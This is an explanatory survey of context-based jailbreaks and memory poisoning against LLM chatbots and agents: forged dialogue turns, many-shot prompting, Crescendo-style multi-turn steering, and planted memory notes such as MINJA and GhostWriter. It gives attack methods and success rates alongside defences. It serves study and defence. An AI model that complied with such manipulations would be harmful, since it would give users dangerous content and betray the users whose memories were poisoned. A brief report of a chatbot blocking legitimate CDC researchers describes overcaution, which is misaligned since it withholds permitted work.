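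The deferral version gives the model a word-substitution exercise to complete before it answers, so that harmless text comes between the request and the answer. On two Llama models, the researchers found that an affirmative opening to a harmful answer was more probable after about 100 words of harmless text than directly after the request, even though the text did not lead into the opening. The exercise also disguises the request, because the forbidden question appears only once the model has made the substitutions.

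Both versions also replace the system prompt, and both include a poor first answer that the attacker asks the model to improve.

The researchers tested ten models on three sets of harmful requests and compared the results with those of four earlier black-box attacks. One was PAIR. The others were DeepInception, which nests the request in layers of fiction; ReNe, which rewrites it and embeds it in an ordinary task; and DRA, which splits it into pieces for the model to reassemble. The table gives success rates for eight of the models on AdvBench, with one query per request.

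| Model | Continuation version | Deferral version | Best earlier attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.5% | 46.7% | 37.1% (DRA) |
| Llama-3-8B | 57.1% | 60.2% | 30.0% (DRA) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0% | 65.4% | 32.7% (ReNe) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 21.7% | 73.5% | 21.7% (ReNe) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 90.6% | 28.7% | 69.8% (DRA) |
| Qwen-2-7B | 46.7% | 71.0% | 75.6% (DRA) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 4.4% | 27.9% | 51.2% (ReNe) |
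| GPT-4o | 13.3% | 52.8% | 47.8% (ReNe) |

At least one version beat all four earlier attacks on eight of the ten models, but neither was reliable on every model. Repeated attempts raised the success rate, which reached 89% on Llama-3.1-8B and 82% on GPT-4o with ten queries per request. These figures come from using Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier, as the judge. With its successor as the judge, the deferral version's success rate on GPT-4o was 73.9% instead of 52.8%.

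The continuation version's success rate fell from 57.1% on Llama-3-8B to 0% on Llama-3.1-8B, and the researchers suspect that the developer had patched the newer model against prefilling. If so, training can teach a model to depart from what it appears to have already said. But the protection seems to have been narrow, since the deferral version did slightly better on the newer model. Russinovich and Salem's forged offer also worked on Llama-3.1-8B for every task they tried, although with five attempts at each.

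Forged assistant turns account for only part of the attack's success. On Llama-3-8B, the continuation version succeeded 57.1% of the time, but this fell to 1.0% without the replaced system prompt and to 14.4% without the poor first answer.

The researchers then took prompts that had already jailbroken Gemma-2-9B and counted how many still got past each of five defences.

| Defence | Continuation version | Deferral version |
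|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 100% | 72.5% |
| Perplexity filter | 100% | 100% |
| Protective system prompt | 100% | 79.8% |
| Safety reminder added to each input | 98.5% | 87.1% |
| Bergeron (a second model that checks the input) | 65.1% | 69.0% |

Readable text predictably passes a perplexity filter, and the four earlier attacks also passed every time. The moderation result is more revealing. The last message in a forged conversation only asks the assistant to improve its previous answer, so it contains little for a filter to flag. The test left out filters that check the model's reply, on the grounds that chat services show replies to users as the model writes them. That is a large omission, because a false history does not disguise a forbidden answer in the reply.

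### Many-shot jailbreaking

One forged exchange suggests to the model that it has complied before, and a few hundred make compliance look like its habit. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) filled a prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions, and ended it with the question they wanted answered. According to Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), the attack became practical when context windows grew from about 4,000 tokens at the start of 2023 to as many as a million a year or so later.

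The attack did not work on Claude 2.0 with five examples but worked consistently with 256, and its success rate was still rising as prompts approached 70,000 tokens. On a set of yes/no questions about malign personality traits, around 128 examples were enough for the attack to work on every model tested, including GPT-4 and Llama 2.

The examples can concern a different subject from the final question. When Anil and colleagues asked for deceptive content, examples about discrimination alone failed, but a mix of examples from every category except deception worked as well as matching ones. An attacker can therefore use the method without having any sample of the forbidden material.

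Forged markers do not have to match the real ones. Swapping the user and assistant labels, translating them, or replacing them with "Question" and "Answer" did not stop the attack and if anything made it stronger. Over many examples, the model's internal representations of the substitute labels came to resemble those of the real ones. Removing real markers from typed text therefore protects less against a long forgery than against a short one.

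#### The power law

Anil and colleagues measured how improbable a harmful reply remained after n examples. On average over many requests, it followed a power law:

−E[log P(harmful reply | n examples)] = C·n^(−α) + K.

The left-hand side is a loss that is zero when the harmful reply is certain and grows as the reply becomes less likely. C sets the starting level, α sets how fast the loss falls as examples are added, and K is a floor the loss cannot go below, however many examples there are.

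Suppose that C is 8, α is 0.5 and K is 0. The loss is then 8/√n, so every fourfold increase in examples halves it. A loss of L corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−L). The second column of probabilities below uses a C of 16 with the same α, and the last column uses the original C with an α of 0.25. All the numbers are invented for illustration.

| Examples | C = 8, α = 0.5 | C = 16, α = 0.5 | C = 8, α = 0.25 |
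|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.00001% | 0.03% |
| 4 | 1.8% | 0.03% | 0.3% |
| 16 | 13.5% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 64 | 36.8% | 13.5% | 5.9% |
| 256 | 60.7% | 36.8% | 13.5% |
| 1,024 | 77.9% | 60.7% | 24.3% |

Doubling C makes the harmful reply roughly 3,000 times less likely in a test with one example, but the attacker can cancel the improvement by using four times as many examples. Halving α has no effect with one example but a large effect with many. The attacker would then need 65,536 examples instead of 256 to reach a 60.7% chance of the harmful reply.

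Fine-tuning changed C but left α mostly unchanged. This was true of ordinary safety training, both on example answers and by reinforcement learning, and of training on harmless responses to many-shot attacks of up to ten examples. K did not change much either. Anil and colleagues acknowledge that such training could be good enough for a model with a short context window, but they found that adding another jailbreak to the examples can lower C again. Context windows have also kept growing. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) list a million tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, over 14 times the length of the longest prompts in the original experiments.

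The difficulty of changing α is probably related to *in-context learning*, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Anil and colleagues found similar power laws on harmless tasks such as answering trivia questions, and larger models generally learned faster from both harmless and jailbreak examples. If the same mechanism is responsible for both, removing the vulnerability might also damage an ability that users want. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) also found the power law for jailbreaks in Llama-3.1-8B.

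*Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) treats each example as evidence. In this account, safety training gives the model a prior that favours a safe mode of response. Each harmful example raises the log-odds of a harmful mode, and each harmless example lowers them. Similar examples provide overlapping evidence, which would explain why Anil and colleagues needed varied examples.

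#### Changing the prompt

Anil and colleagues tested two changes to the prompt against an attack with 205 examples that succeeded 61% of the time. Putting examples of refusals before the attacker's text reduced the success rate only to 54%. Putting written warnings both before and after the text reduced it to 2%. The researchers did not measure whether the warnings made the chatbot less useful to honest users, and nobody in the test rewrote the attack to get round the warnings.

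Position may explain part of the difference, because the refusals came before hundreds of harmful examples while one of the warnings came after them. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) supports this explanation. Its defence, SafeEnd, adds one fixed example of safe behaviour at the end of the prompt. This substantially reduced the success of many-shot attacks on open and API-based models and largely preserved the models' usefulness.

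### Removing warnings from a real conversation

Tang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-turn Jailbreaking via Global Refinement and Active Fabrication*, argue that refusals and safety warnings in the conversation history make later refusals more likely. In their attack, the attacker holds a real conversation with the model but edits the history along the way, deleting exchanges that ended in refusal and removing warnings from the rest.

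In a test on 50 requests, the editing alone raised the success rate on five of six models by 4 to 14 percentage points and lowered it on Claude 3.5 Haiku by 2 points, a difference of one request. When the attack also rewrote its remaining questions after each reply, adding the editing raised the success rate on all six models, by 2 to 14 points. The effect is fairly consistent in direction but modest, and the sample is small. Rewriting the questions usually had a larger effect.

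### Storing, signing and refusing history

These attacks depend on inserting text the model never wrote or removing text it did write, so a provider can defend against them without retraining.

The most direct method is to keep the conversation on the provider's servers and accept only the new message. SecurityWeek quotes Russinovich and Salem as saying that Copilot and ChatGPT work this way and are not susceptible to their attack. The drawback is the cost of storing every user's conversations. This method also doesn't help against markers typed into a message, because those arrive inside a genuine user turn.

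Russinovich and Salem suggest digital signatures as an alternative that needs fewer resources. The provider computes a code from the conversation and a secret key, sends it with the reply, and checks it when the conversation comes back. If anyone has altered the conversation, the code no longer matches. The signature has to cover the whole conversation, because otherwise an attacker like the one Tang and colleagues describe could delete a refusal and leave only correctly signed replies. People who run an open-weight model on their own computers can skip the check, so Russinovich and Salem suggest that such models would need it built into how they process input.

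Anthropic now does something similar to hinder *distillation*, the training of another model on Claude's outputs. Its newer models return their reasoning as encrypted "thinking blocks", which developers send back with the next request. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that the API checks whether the system prompt, tools and messages before a block are the ones that produced it, and returns an error if they aren't. The check covers every account using Claude Fable 5.2 or Claude Mythos 5.2, and accounts created since 31 August 2026 on four other models. Jailbreakers could still get forged histories past it. If developers choose to have the affected blocks dropped, the edited conversation goes through. A history invented from scratch contains no thinking blocks, so there would be nothing to check.

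The gaps are partly deliberate, because honest developers edit histories too. They summarise old turns to save space, for example, or insert reminders.

Providers can also reject assistant text written by the client. Anthropic's guide *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, still current in mid-2025, recommended prefilling to control the format of an answer or keep Claude in character. By October 2026, Anthropic was warning developers that a prefilled request to Claude Haiku 5.5 can return an error. But this restriction covers only the reply in progress, and the continuation version of the Dialogue Injection Attack puts its opening in an earlier turn because the attacker cannot write the current one.

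Anthropic's API still accepts earlier assistant turns from the client, and is designed for developers to send previous messages back with each request. Since 2 November 2026, developers have been able to leave the conversation on Anthropic's servers instead, but this feature is optional, in beta and meant to make long conversations faster. OpenAI's API accepted forged assistant turns in March 2025, when *Dialogue Injection Attack* appeared, and Google's accepted them later that year in Duan and Qian's experiments. Either company may have tightened its rules since.

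Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and Mukharom (November 2026), in *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers*, compared eight families of defence across 3,249 sessions and three families of model. They measured whether a model adopted a false statement planted in its context, so their results concern poisoning in general more than jailbreaks. Checks on the stored history caught all 126 alterations for each model, with no false positives. This is to be expected, because the checks compare the text with a fingerprint of the original, but they require an original that the attacker hasn't touched. Filters that looked for suspicious patterns flagged between 35% and 50% of harmless sessions.

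A defence that separated material by where it came from did much better. Models adopted the planted statement at most 1.2% of the time, and the defence disrupted no harmless sessions. In a further test with direct commands to accept a falsehood, it blocked commands in a recognisable format but let through those in plain wording, which worked about 48% of the time. None of the checks flagged a falsehood that an attacker had spread over several individually harmless fragments.

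Authentication also cannot help when an attacker gets the model to write the compromising turns itself, because the history is then real and every signature will be valid.

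## Steering a chatbot to compliance over several turns

An attacker who cannot forge a chatbot's replies may still be able to get the chatbot to write the replies they would have forged. In this kind of jailbreak, the attacker actually sends every user message and the model itself writes every reply. The attacker's early messages look harmless, and each later one builds on something the model has already said.

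### Crescendo

The best-known version is Crescendo, which Russinovich and Salem published with Ronen Eldan at Microsoft in 2024. The attacker begins with general questions about a subject, then asks for something slightly more specific each turn, often by referring to the model's last answer.

Our restaurant customer might try to learn the secret menu without asking for it. He could ask the cooking assistant what will be in season next month, and then ask for six recipes in the restaurant's style. The menu is in the system prompt, so the recipes reflect it. He then picks two of the six and asks how the chef would serve them. Each answer can bring him closer to the real dishes.

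Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, a framework for comparing such attacks, write the model's reply at turn t as

rₜ = M(qₜ | Hₜ₋₁),

where qₜ is the new message and Hₜ₋₁ is every message and reply before it. A suffix attack works by changing q. Crescendo leaves q looking ordinary and works through H, which by the last turn contains the model's own partial answers. A model tends to continue what it has started, as it does with forged turns, but here it really did start it.

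In automated versions of Crescendo, a second language model writes each message after reading the target's latest reply. If the target refuses, the attacking model rewrites the message and tries again.

### Echo Chamber

*Echo Chamber* (Alobaid, 2025), written for the AI security company NeuralTrust, describes a related attack. The attacker never states the forbidden goal and only hints at it in early messages. The model's replies develop the hints, and the attacker then refers back to those replies and asks for more. Alobaid calls this context poisoning, although the model writes most of the harmful material in the context.

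He reports success rates above 90% for sexism, violence, hate speech and pornography, about 80% for misinformation and self-harm, and above 40% for profanity and illegal activity. These figures are hard to rely on. He gives a total of 200 attempts per model, but ten attempts at each of two versions of the attack in eight categories make 160. He names five models in his summary but mentions only two when describing the experiment. He also notes that most successes came within one to three turns, so the gradual build-up can be very short.

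### Why filters that read one message miss these attacks

As in a forged conversation, the last message may only ask the chatbot to expand on an earlier point. A student revising for an exam could send the same words. A filter that reads only that message has to treat the attacker and the student alike, so making it stricter would block the student too. *Conf-Guard* (2026), which proposes a detector for whole conversations, notes that most classifiers judge single turns and cannot use the history.

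A filter on the model's replies has a better chance of stopping this attack, as it does against forged history. But if the attacker collects the answer in pieces over several replies, each piece may look acceptable on its own.

### SafeDialBench

*SafeDialBench* (Cao, Jing and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 4,053 hostile dialogues of three to ten turns, in English and Chinese. Human annotators wrote the user's side of each dialogue, following one of seven attack strategies, and GPT-4, Doubao or ChatGLM wrote the assistant's. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored each of the tested model's replies from 1 to 10 on whether the model recognised the danger, handled it safely and held its position under pressure. A dialogue's score was the lowest score for any of its turns, and a score below seven counted as a successful attack.

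By this measure, Baichuan2-7B-Chat did worst, with an attack success rate of 69.6%, and GPT-4o did best. The choice of threshold matters a good deal because the average scores of the 18 models tested in both languages all lay between 6.6 and 8.3. A slightly stricter or more lenient judge could therefore change the result for many dialogues.

Safety scores fluctuated over the first three turns and fell markedly after the fourth, especially on ethics and aggression. Resistance may have weakened as the conversations went on, but the later messages also probably asked for worse things, because the annotators were steering each conversation towards something harmful. The result comes from a single strategy, the fallacy attack, which argues from false premises.

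Cao and colleagues also gave each model the original dialogue up to the turn being tested, including another model's replies. A model that would have refused at the second turn therefore reached the fifth with no refusal in its context. This makes the test closer to forged history than to Crescendo.

The two strategies most similar to Crescendo and Echo Chamber had little effect on the four strong models that Cao and colleagues examined in detail. One moves gradually from a harmless topic to a harmful one, and the other hides the subject behind neutral descriptions and pronouns. A fixed script may be a poor test of these strategies because it can't adapt to the model's replies.

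### Five conversation patterns

In *Pattern Enhanced Multi-Turn Jailbreaking*, Nihal, Wen and colleagues (2025) used an attack that adapts to the chatbot's replies. A language model pursued 300 harmful objectives in conversations of up to four turns, rewriting messages or going back a step when it made no progress. Each conversation followed one of five patterns: learning a technical subject, sharing a personal experience, exploring a hypothetical scenario, seeking information or solving a problem.

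The most effective pattern varied from model to model. Problem solving worked best on DeepSeek's chat model, with a success rate of 84.0%, and information seeking worked best on GPT-4o-mini, at 73.3%. Across the 12 models, the success rate of each model's most effective pattern ranged from 36.7% of objectives on Claude 3 Haiku to 95.3% on Mistral-7B. At least one of the five patterns succeeded on 75% to 100% of objectives, depending on the model.

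Nihal and colleagues conclude that a model can resist one attack pattern and still be vulnerable to another. Their tests of defences support this. Fine-tuning three open models against particular patterns reduced attack success rates by 15 to 32 percentage points more for those patterns than for the others.

The higher figures for "any pattern" are weaker evidence because the attacker gets five attempts. Five independent attempts with a 36.7% chance each would succeed at least once about 90% of the time, more than the 75% observed on Claude 3 Haiku. Attempts at the same objective aren't independent, since some objectives are harder than others, and the other four patterns worked less well on that model. But without a test that repeats one pattern five times, we can't tell how much varying the pattern helped.

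Zhang and colleagues ran a similar comparison with two other attacks. X-Teaming prepares a different strategy for each run, while Crescendo uses the same strategy every time, so its runs differ only by chance. Crescendo reached a high success rate within a few runs. X-Teaming improved more slowly and ended up with about the same rate, so repeating one strategy worked as well as planning different ones, at least in this test.

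### Cisco's tests and the 88% headline

In July 2026, The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* relayed a Wall Street Journal report about researchers at the networking company Cisco. The researchers had obtained information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns by gradually steering the conversations. The article also gave attack success rates of 8% to 88% across 15 models, and its headline mentioned the 88% figure alongside biological weapons.

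That figure almost certainly comes from a general test of misuse. In May, *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) had reported Cisco's results for 15 models from the same five companies, with success rates from 7.89% to 88.30%. The test covered many subjects, including murder, hate speech and the extraction of hidden prompts. The Next Web does not say how many biological queries there were, how often they succeeded or what standard Cisco used to judge the answers. Its article therefore supports the claim that all three chatbots gave some information of this kind, but not that any of them did so 88% of the time.

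The table shows nine of the 15 models in the May test.

| Model | Single-turn success rate | Multi-turn success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |
| Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.7% | 23.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
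| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |

The 88% rate came from one configuration of one xAI model, and turning on its reasoning mode halved it. The median multi-turn rate for the 15 models was 16.2%, and only two exceeded 50%.

Cisco's multi-turn rate is the share of attacks that succeeded. There were about 4.8 attacks per conversation, so the share of conversations with at least one success could be higher. Cisco labelled an attack successful if it met the attacker's objective, but Conley and Chang do not explain how people and software divided the labelling. They caution that Cisco chose difficult prompts, including many with high success rates, and that the results describe the models without the filters and system prompts of a finished product.

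Cisco has a commercial interest in the subject. Its keynote slides promote a security product called AI Defense (Cisco, 2026), and its slides for another talk list developing and deploying protections among its research team's tasks (Cisco, 2026). This is a reason to be wary of the most alarming figure, though the report presents the low rates as plainly as the high ones.

### Several turns or several attempts?

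Amy Chang, who leads Cisco's AI threat research, told the Journal that no model can be completely protected from a user who is persistent enough. A user can persist by continuing one conversation or by starting many, and studies of multi-turn attacks often don't separate the two.

*AutoAdv* (2025) reports a success rate of 86% with five turns and 35% with one. It attributes the difference to gradual steering and to the attacker learning from each reply. But five independent single-turn attempts, each with a 35% chance of success, would succeed at least once 88% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, so the figure would probably be lower, but retrying alone could still account for much of the difference.

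Spreading an attack over several turns does not always make it more effective. *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024) compared single-turn and multi-turn versions of the same attacks and found that some models were more vulnerable to one version and some to the other. It ran each prompt only once, so chance may explain part of the difference. In Cisco's test, all three of Amazon's Nova models failed much more often on single prompts than over several turns. But Cisco did not use matched attacks in its single-turn and multi-turn tests, so its figures can't isolate the effect of adding turns, whether a model failed more often or less.

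Zhang and colleagues measured how much published success rates depend on test conditions. They ran five multi-turn attacks on 159 harmful requests, first with each attack's original settings and up to 50 messages, then with at most ten messages and no restarts. They also tested the effect of counting an attack as successful only when three different judges agreed. These are the results for GPT-5.

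| Attack | Original settings and judge | Ten messages, original judge | Ten messages, three judges agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 18.3% |
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 11.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 10.7% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 25.2% |

Chain of Attack fell from first place to third. Crescendo, the weakest of the five attacks under the original conditions, came second on GPT-5 and first on the other three models. Only Crescendo and X-Teaming write each message based on the model's replies. Replacing Crescendo's method of writing messages with that of another attack substantially lowered its success rate.

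Single-turn attacks can also adapt to the model's replies. PAIR reads each refusal and rewrites its request, but sends the new version as a fresh attempt. Nihal and colleagues list success rates of 44% for PAIR and 96% for Chain of Attack on Vicuna-13B, and 4% and 32% respectively on Llama-2-13B. This is better evidence that conversation helps than a comparison with a single message. But both models are old, and Chain of Attack sends more messages per attempt, so it would still have an advantage if both attacks were given the same number of attempts.

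None of these experiments compares single-turn and multi-turn attacks on current models using the same number of messages and the same judge, so it is an open question whether conversation makes a model more likely to comply than the extra attempts alone would. The advantage of multi-turn attacks over filters that read one message at a time is much better established. Such a filter reads an innocent-looking follow-up question without the earlier messages that give it its meaning, whereas an openly forbidden request remains recognisable however many times it is retried.

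### Scoring the whole conversation

The obvious remedy is to give the detector the earlier turns, which Anthropic's newer classifiers already use when they check a reply. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) tested its own detector, JDPI, with and without the earlier turns on a fixed set of recorded conversations. A conversation counted as flagged if the detector flagged any turn in it.

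| What JDPI read | Attacks missed | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| Current user message only | 6.3% | 51.2% |
| All user messages so far | 4.2% | 22.0% |

The history improved both figures, with most of the gain in false positives. False positives accumulate when a single flagged turn is enough to flag the whole conversation. If a detector wrongly flags 2% of harmless messages, and its errors are independent, it would flag about a third of harmless 20-message conversations. Context can reduce these errors by showing that an odd-looking question belongs to an innocent discussion.

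Even so, a false-alarm rate of 22% is far too high for automatic blocking. If one conversation in a thousand were an attack, JDPI would raise about 230 false alarms for every attack it caught. It also analyses only the user's messages, whereas in Crescendo and Echo Chamber much of the evidence of an attack is in the model's replies.

Giving a detector more of the conversation does not always help. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) studied detectors that look for signs of a harmful request in a model's gradients. Scoring each turn separately and taking the highest score worked better than scoring the accumulated conversation on Llama-3.1-8B, but worse on Qwen2.5-7B. In a long conversation, many harmless messages can dilute the signal from a few suspicious ones. Results on a set of human-written attacks also did not carry over reliably to Crescendo, which fits Nihal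 and colleagues' finding that defences against one pattern give less protection against others.

The choice of harmless conversations also affects the results. *Conf-Guard* takes its attacks from professional red-teaming and its harmless examples from ordinary chatbot use. These differ in many ways besides intent, so a detector could score well by recognising the style of red-teaming. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) addresses this by adding artificial conversations that are harmless but resemble attacks, with growing complexity, changes of subject and many turns, as a chemistry tutorial might well have. False-positive rates measured only on casual chat could therefore understate how often a detector wrongly flags the people most likely to ask detailed technical questions. The Next Web reports one such case, in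 which Claude's restrictions blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention who were working with pathogen information during a hantavirus outbreak.

These tests also mostly replay attacks from existing collections, so the attacker cannot adapt to the detector. One way to adapt is to split a malicious task among several conversations. Mascellino (2026), in *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks*, reports that Cisco's threat intelligence group, Talos, read real attackers' prompt logs and found them doing this. A detector that starts afresh with each conversation would check only one part of the task at a time.

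## Content planted in threads and long-term memory

In February 2026, Microsoft reported that companies were planting advertisements in the memories of AI assistants, a practice it calls *AI Recommendation Poisoning*. They usually do this with a "Summarize with AI" button on a web page. The button is a link that opens the visitor's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains instructions to summarize the page and then remember the company as a trusted source. A visitor who clicks gets the summary, but the assistant may also store a lasting preference for the company that the visitor never expressed.

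Microsoft's researchers looked at links to AI assistants in 60 days of email traffic and found 50 different prompts of this kind, from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and legal services. All were real businesses, and one sold security products. Most of the published examples are requests for a single endorsement, but the most aggressive prompts put whole passages of marketing copy into memory. Free software for making the buttons was easy to find.

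These figures count attempts. Microsoft does not report how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the note or how many recommendations changed. It says results varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier.

The olive oil seller in the earlier example hid its instruction in a web page, which an application can label as outside material. A prefilled prompt arrives as the user's own message, so the application labels it "user" and gives it the user's authority. A defence that treats only web pages and documents as untrusted would let the prompt through.

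### Saved, retrieved, acted on

A planted note has no effect until three things have happened. The assistant has to save it, a later question has to bring it back into the context window, and the model has to act on it. The chance that the whole attack works is

P(attack) = P(saved) × P(retrieved | saved) × P(acted on | retrieved).

As a hypothetical example, if these chances are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.8, the attack works 24% of the time (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.24). Halving any one of them lowers that to 12%, so a defender can start with whichever is easiest to change.

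That calculation covers one later question, but a saved note can be retrieved many times. Suppose that the home cook asks five relevant questions and that the outcomes are independent. Once saved, the note has a 0.4 chance of working on each question and a 0.92 chance of working at least once. Including the chance that the note is saved in the first place, the attack has a 0.55 chance of success. Halving the chance of retrieval reduces this only to 0.40, while halving the chance of saving reduces it to 0.28. Other things being equal, it is therefore best to stop a lasting note before the assistant saves it.

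In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) measured the three stages separately. They hid instructions in documents that a user then asked an assistant to process, such as news articles, legal filings and code. An automated search had found wordings that could carry many different false notes. Later conversations did not include the document. The table covers cases where the note was meant to change how an AI agent carries out tasks and the later task was on a related subject.

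| Model | Saved | Retrieved, if saved | Acted on, if retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0% | 98% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 96% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 94% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 95% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81.0% | 95% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 88.5% | 95% | 80% |

Nearly all of Claude's resistance was at the first stage. Once a note was in memory, Claude acted on it 60% of the time, slightly less often than the others. It saved false notes about a user's preferences or beliefs much more often, in 64.2% of cases.

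The researchers then tried some of the successful attacks by hand on the public chatbots. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false note in 24 of 25 cases, and Kimi in 22 of 25. Because this test used only attacks that had already worked, the counts show that the problem exists in finished products but not how common it is.

### Six ways to get a note saved

In June 2026, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, published a systematic study of how hostile content gets into memory. An agent may save something because a text tells it to, or because its system prompt has a standing policy of keeping useful information. It may also condense a long conversation into notes when the context window fills up, which developers call *compaction*. Some agents turn a completed task into a procedure for next time. The study describes six classes of attack on these routes:

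- **Explicit command insertion** tells the agent outright to remember something.
- **Conditional command insertion** tells the agent to save something once the user gives a common reply such as "yes".
- **Salience-driven compaction poisoning** repeats a claim, word for word or in paraphrase, so that it seems important enough to survive compaction.
- **Policy-conformant fact injection** presents a false claim as the kind of fact the agent normally keeps.
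- **False precedent insertion** supplies an invented record of a past task that went well, for the agent to imitate.
- **Skill-procedure insertion** slips an extra step into a task, which the agent then saves as part of the procedure.

Dash and colleagues tested these on two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, both running OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, with a benchmark of 3,240 cases. After one session they inspected the agent's memory for the planted instruction. In a second session they asked a related question and checked whether the instruction affected the answer. They call the second measure "retrieval success", but it covers both retrieving the note and acting on it, and they calculated it only for notes the agent had saved.

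| Attack | OpenClaw: saved | OpenClaw: followed, if saved | HERMES: saved | HERMES: followed, if saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | 18.3% | 44.2% | 42.7% | 86.3% |
| Conditional command | 67.9% | 13.8% | 76.0% | 92.8% |
| Compaction poisoning | 45.1% | 11.3% | 85.2% | 69.9% |
| Disguised fact | 8.3% | 5.9% | 64.5% | 42.1% |
| False precedent | 31.7% | 11.7% | 73.3% | 35.5% |
| Skill procedure | Not applicable | Not applicable | 58.3% | 61.7% |

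Multiplying the success rates of the two stages gives the rate for the whole attack. For conditional commands it is about 70% on HERMES and 9% on OpenClaw, and for disguised facts it is 27% and 0.5%. Since both agents ran the same model, the difference must come from how they handle memory. HERMES saves more readily and puts its saved notes into the system prompt at the start of every session, which helps it remember a user's affairs but also makes it easier to poison. OpenClaw searches its memory only when the model decides to.

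OpenClaw saved far more of the conditional commands than of the explicit ones. The user's "yes" may have looked like permission, although the user was agreeing to something else.

Two limits of the study are that it used only one model and that, for email, Slack and web browsing, the agent received the hostile text in a labelled block instead of fetching it.

### Email assistants and shared memories

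Strangers can easily plant content in the memory of an assistant that reads incoming mail. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) call their version of this attack GhostWriter in *When Agents Remember Too Much*. The attacker might send an email saying that a colleague has a new address. The assistant saves the address, and when the user later asks it to write to the colleague, the message goes to the attacker. The attacker needs no access to the assistant, and the user doesn't have to open the email.

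Torres and colleagues tried 16 such scenarios on five memory systems, each with four models. The assistants saved about 98% of the planted content, and the average activation rate after retrieval was about 60%. The memory systems had no security rules about what to save, which helps explain the 98%. The few failures came from two systems that rewrite incoming material before storing it and sometimes lost the attacker's point.

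Other agents keep a single memory for all their users. It contains past requests with the agent's reasoning, and the agent imitates the most similar examples when a new request arrives. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) showed in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* that any user can poison such a memory by making requests, an attack they call MINJA.

Suppose a shop uses an agent that works this way, and our olive oil seller poses as a customer. He asks for a rival's oil and adds a few sentences claiming that his own brand has replaced it. The agent follows the claim in its reasoning and saves the request and the reasoning together. The seller then makes similar requests, cutting part of the added text each time. The agent imitates its own earlier examples, so it keeps making the substitution after the added text is gone. Its memory now holds records in which an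 ordinary request leads to the wrong product. When another customer asks for the rival's oil, the agent finds these records and copies them.

Dong and colleagues tested MINJA on agents for medical records, online shopping and general questions, using GPT-4 and GPT-4o. On average, 98.2% of the attack requests and 76.8% of the victims' later requests produced the reasoning the attacker intended. On one set of medical records, the second figure fell from 68.9% to 31.1% as the number of harmless requests in the memory rose from 25 to 100, but it hardly changed on the shopping site. A busy service would have far more than 100, so an attacker there might need many more poisoned records.

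### How a note comes back

Memory systems usually retrieve the notes most similar in meaning to the user's new message, so a planted note is less likely to affect unrelated tasks. In the agent tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, a separate model chose which notes to retrieve. It picked the false one at least 94% of the time for related tasks and at most 18% for unrelated ones.

An attacker can use the same mechanism by writing the note to resemble the questions it should answer. MINJA's final records are easy to retrieve because they contain ordinary requests. For GhostWriter, Torres and colleagues describe a program that rewrites an email until it is close enough in meaning to typical office messages on the chosen subject. It needs only a public collection of emails, not knowledge of the victim's memory.

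*InjecMEM* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a single message to target questions about a whole subject, such as health. The message begins with a long list of the subject's common terms, so it plausibly matches many different questions. MemoryOS, the main test system, retrieved the message for the first related question after the attack 61.4% of the time. Over the first 50 related questions, the rate was 35.4%, because newer memories competed with the planted one.

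### Why the model acts on it

The second part of InjecMEM's message is a short string that makes the model produce an output of the attacker's choice. Tian and colleagues found it with a version of GCG, the search behind the adversarial suffixes of 2023. Ordinary GCG fits a string to one position in one prompt, but an attacker cannot know which other memories will surround the message or how far down it will appear. The new version therefore minimises an average,

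L(c) = E₍ᵢ,ₚ₎[−log P(y | Cᵢ,ₚ(c))],

where c is the string, y is the chosen output, and Cᵢ,ₚ(c) is a made-up prompt i with the string inserted at position p.

With this change, the string worked 76.6% of the time on Qwen2.5-7B when MemoryOS retrieved the message, while strings from ordinary GCG never worked. Across all the questions, MemoryOS retrieved the message 46.5% of the time on average, for an overall success rate of 35.6%. The chosen output was a fixed insult, so the experiment shows control over the reply but provides little evidence about subtler manipulation.

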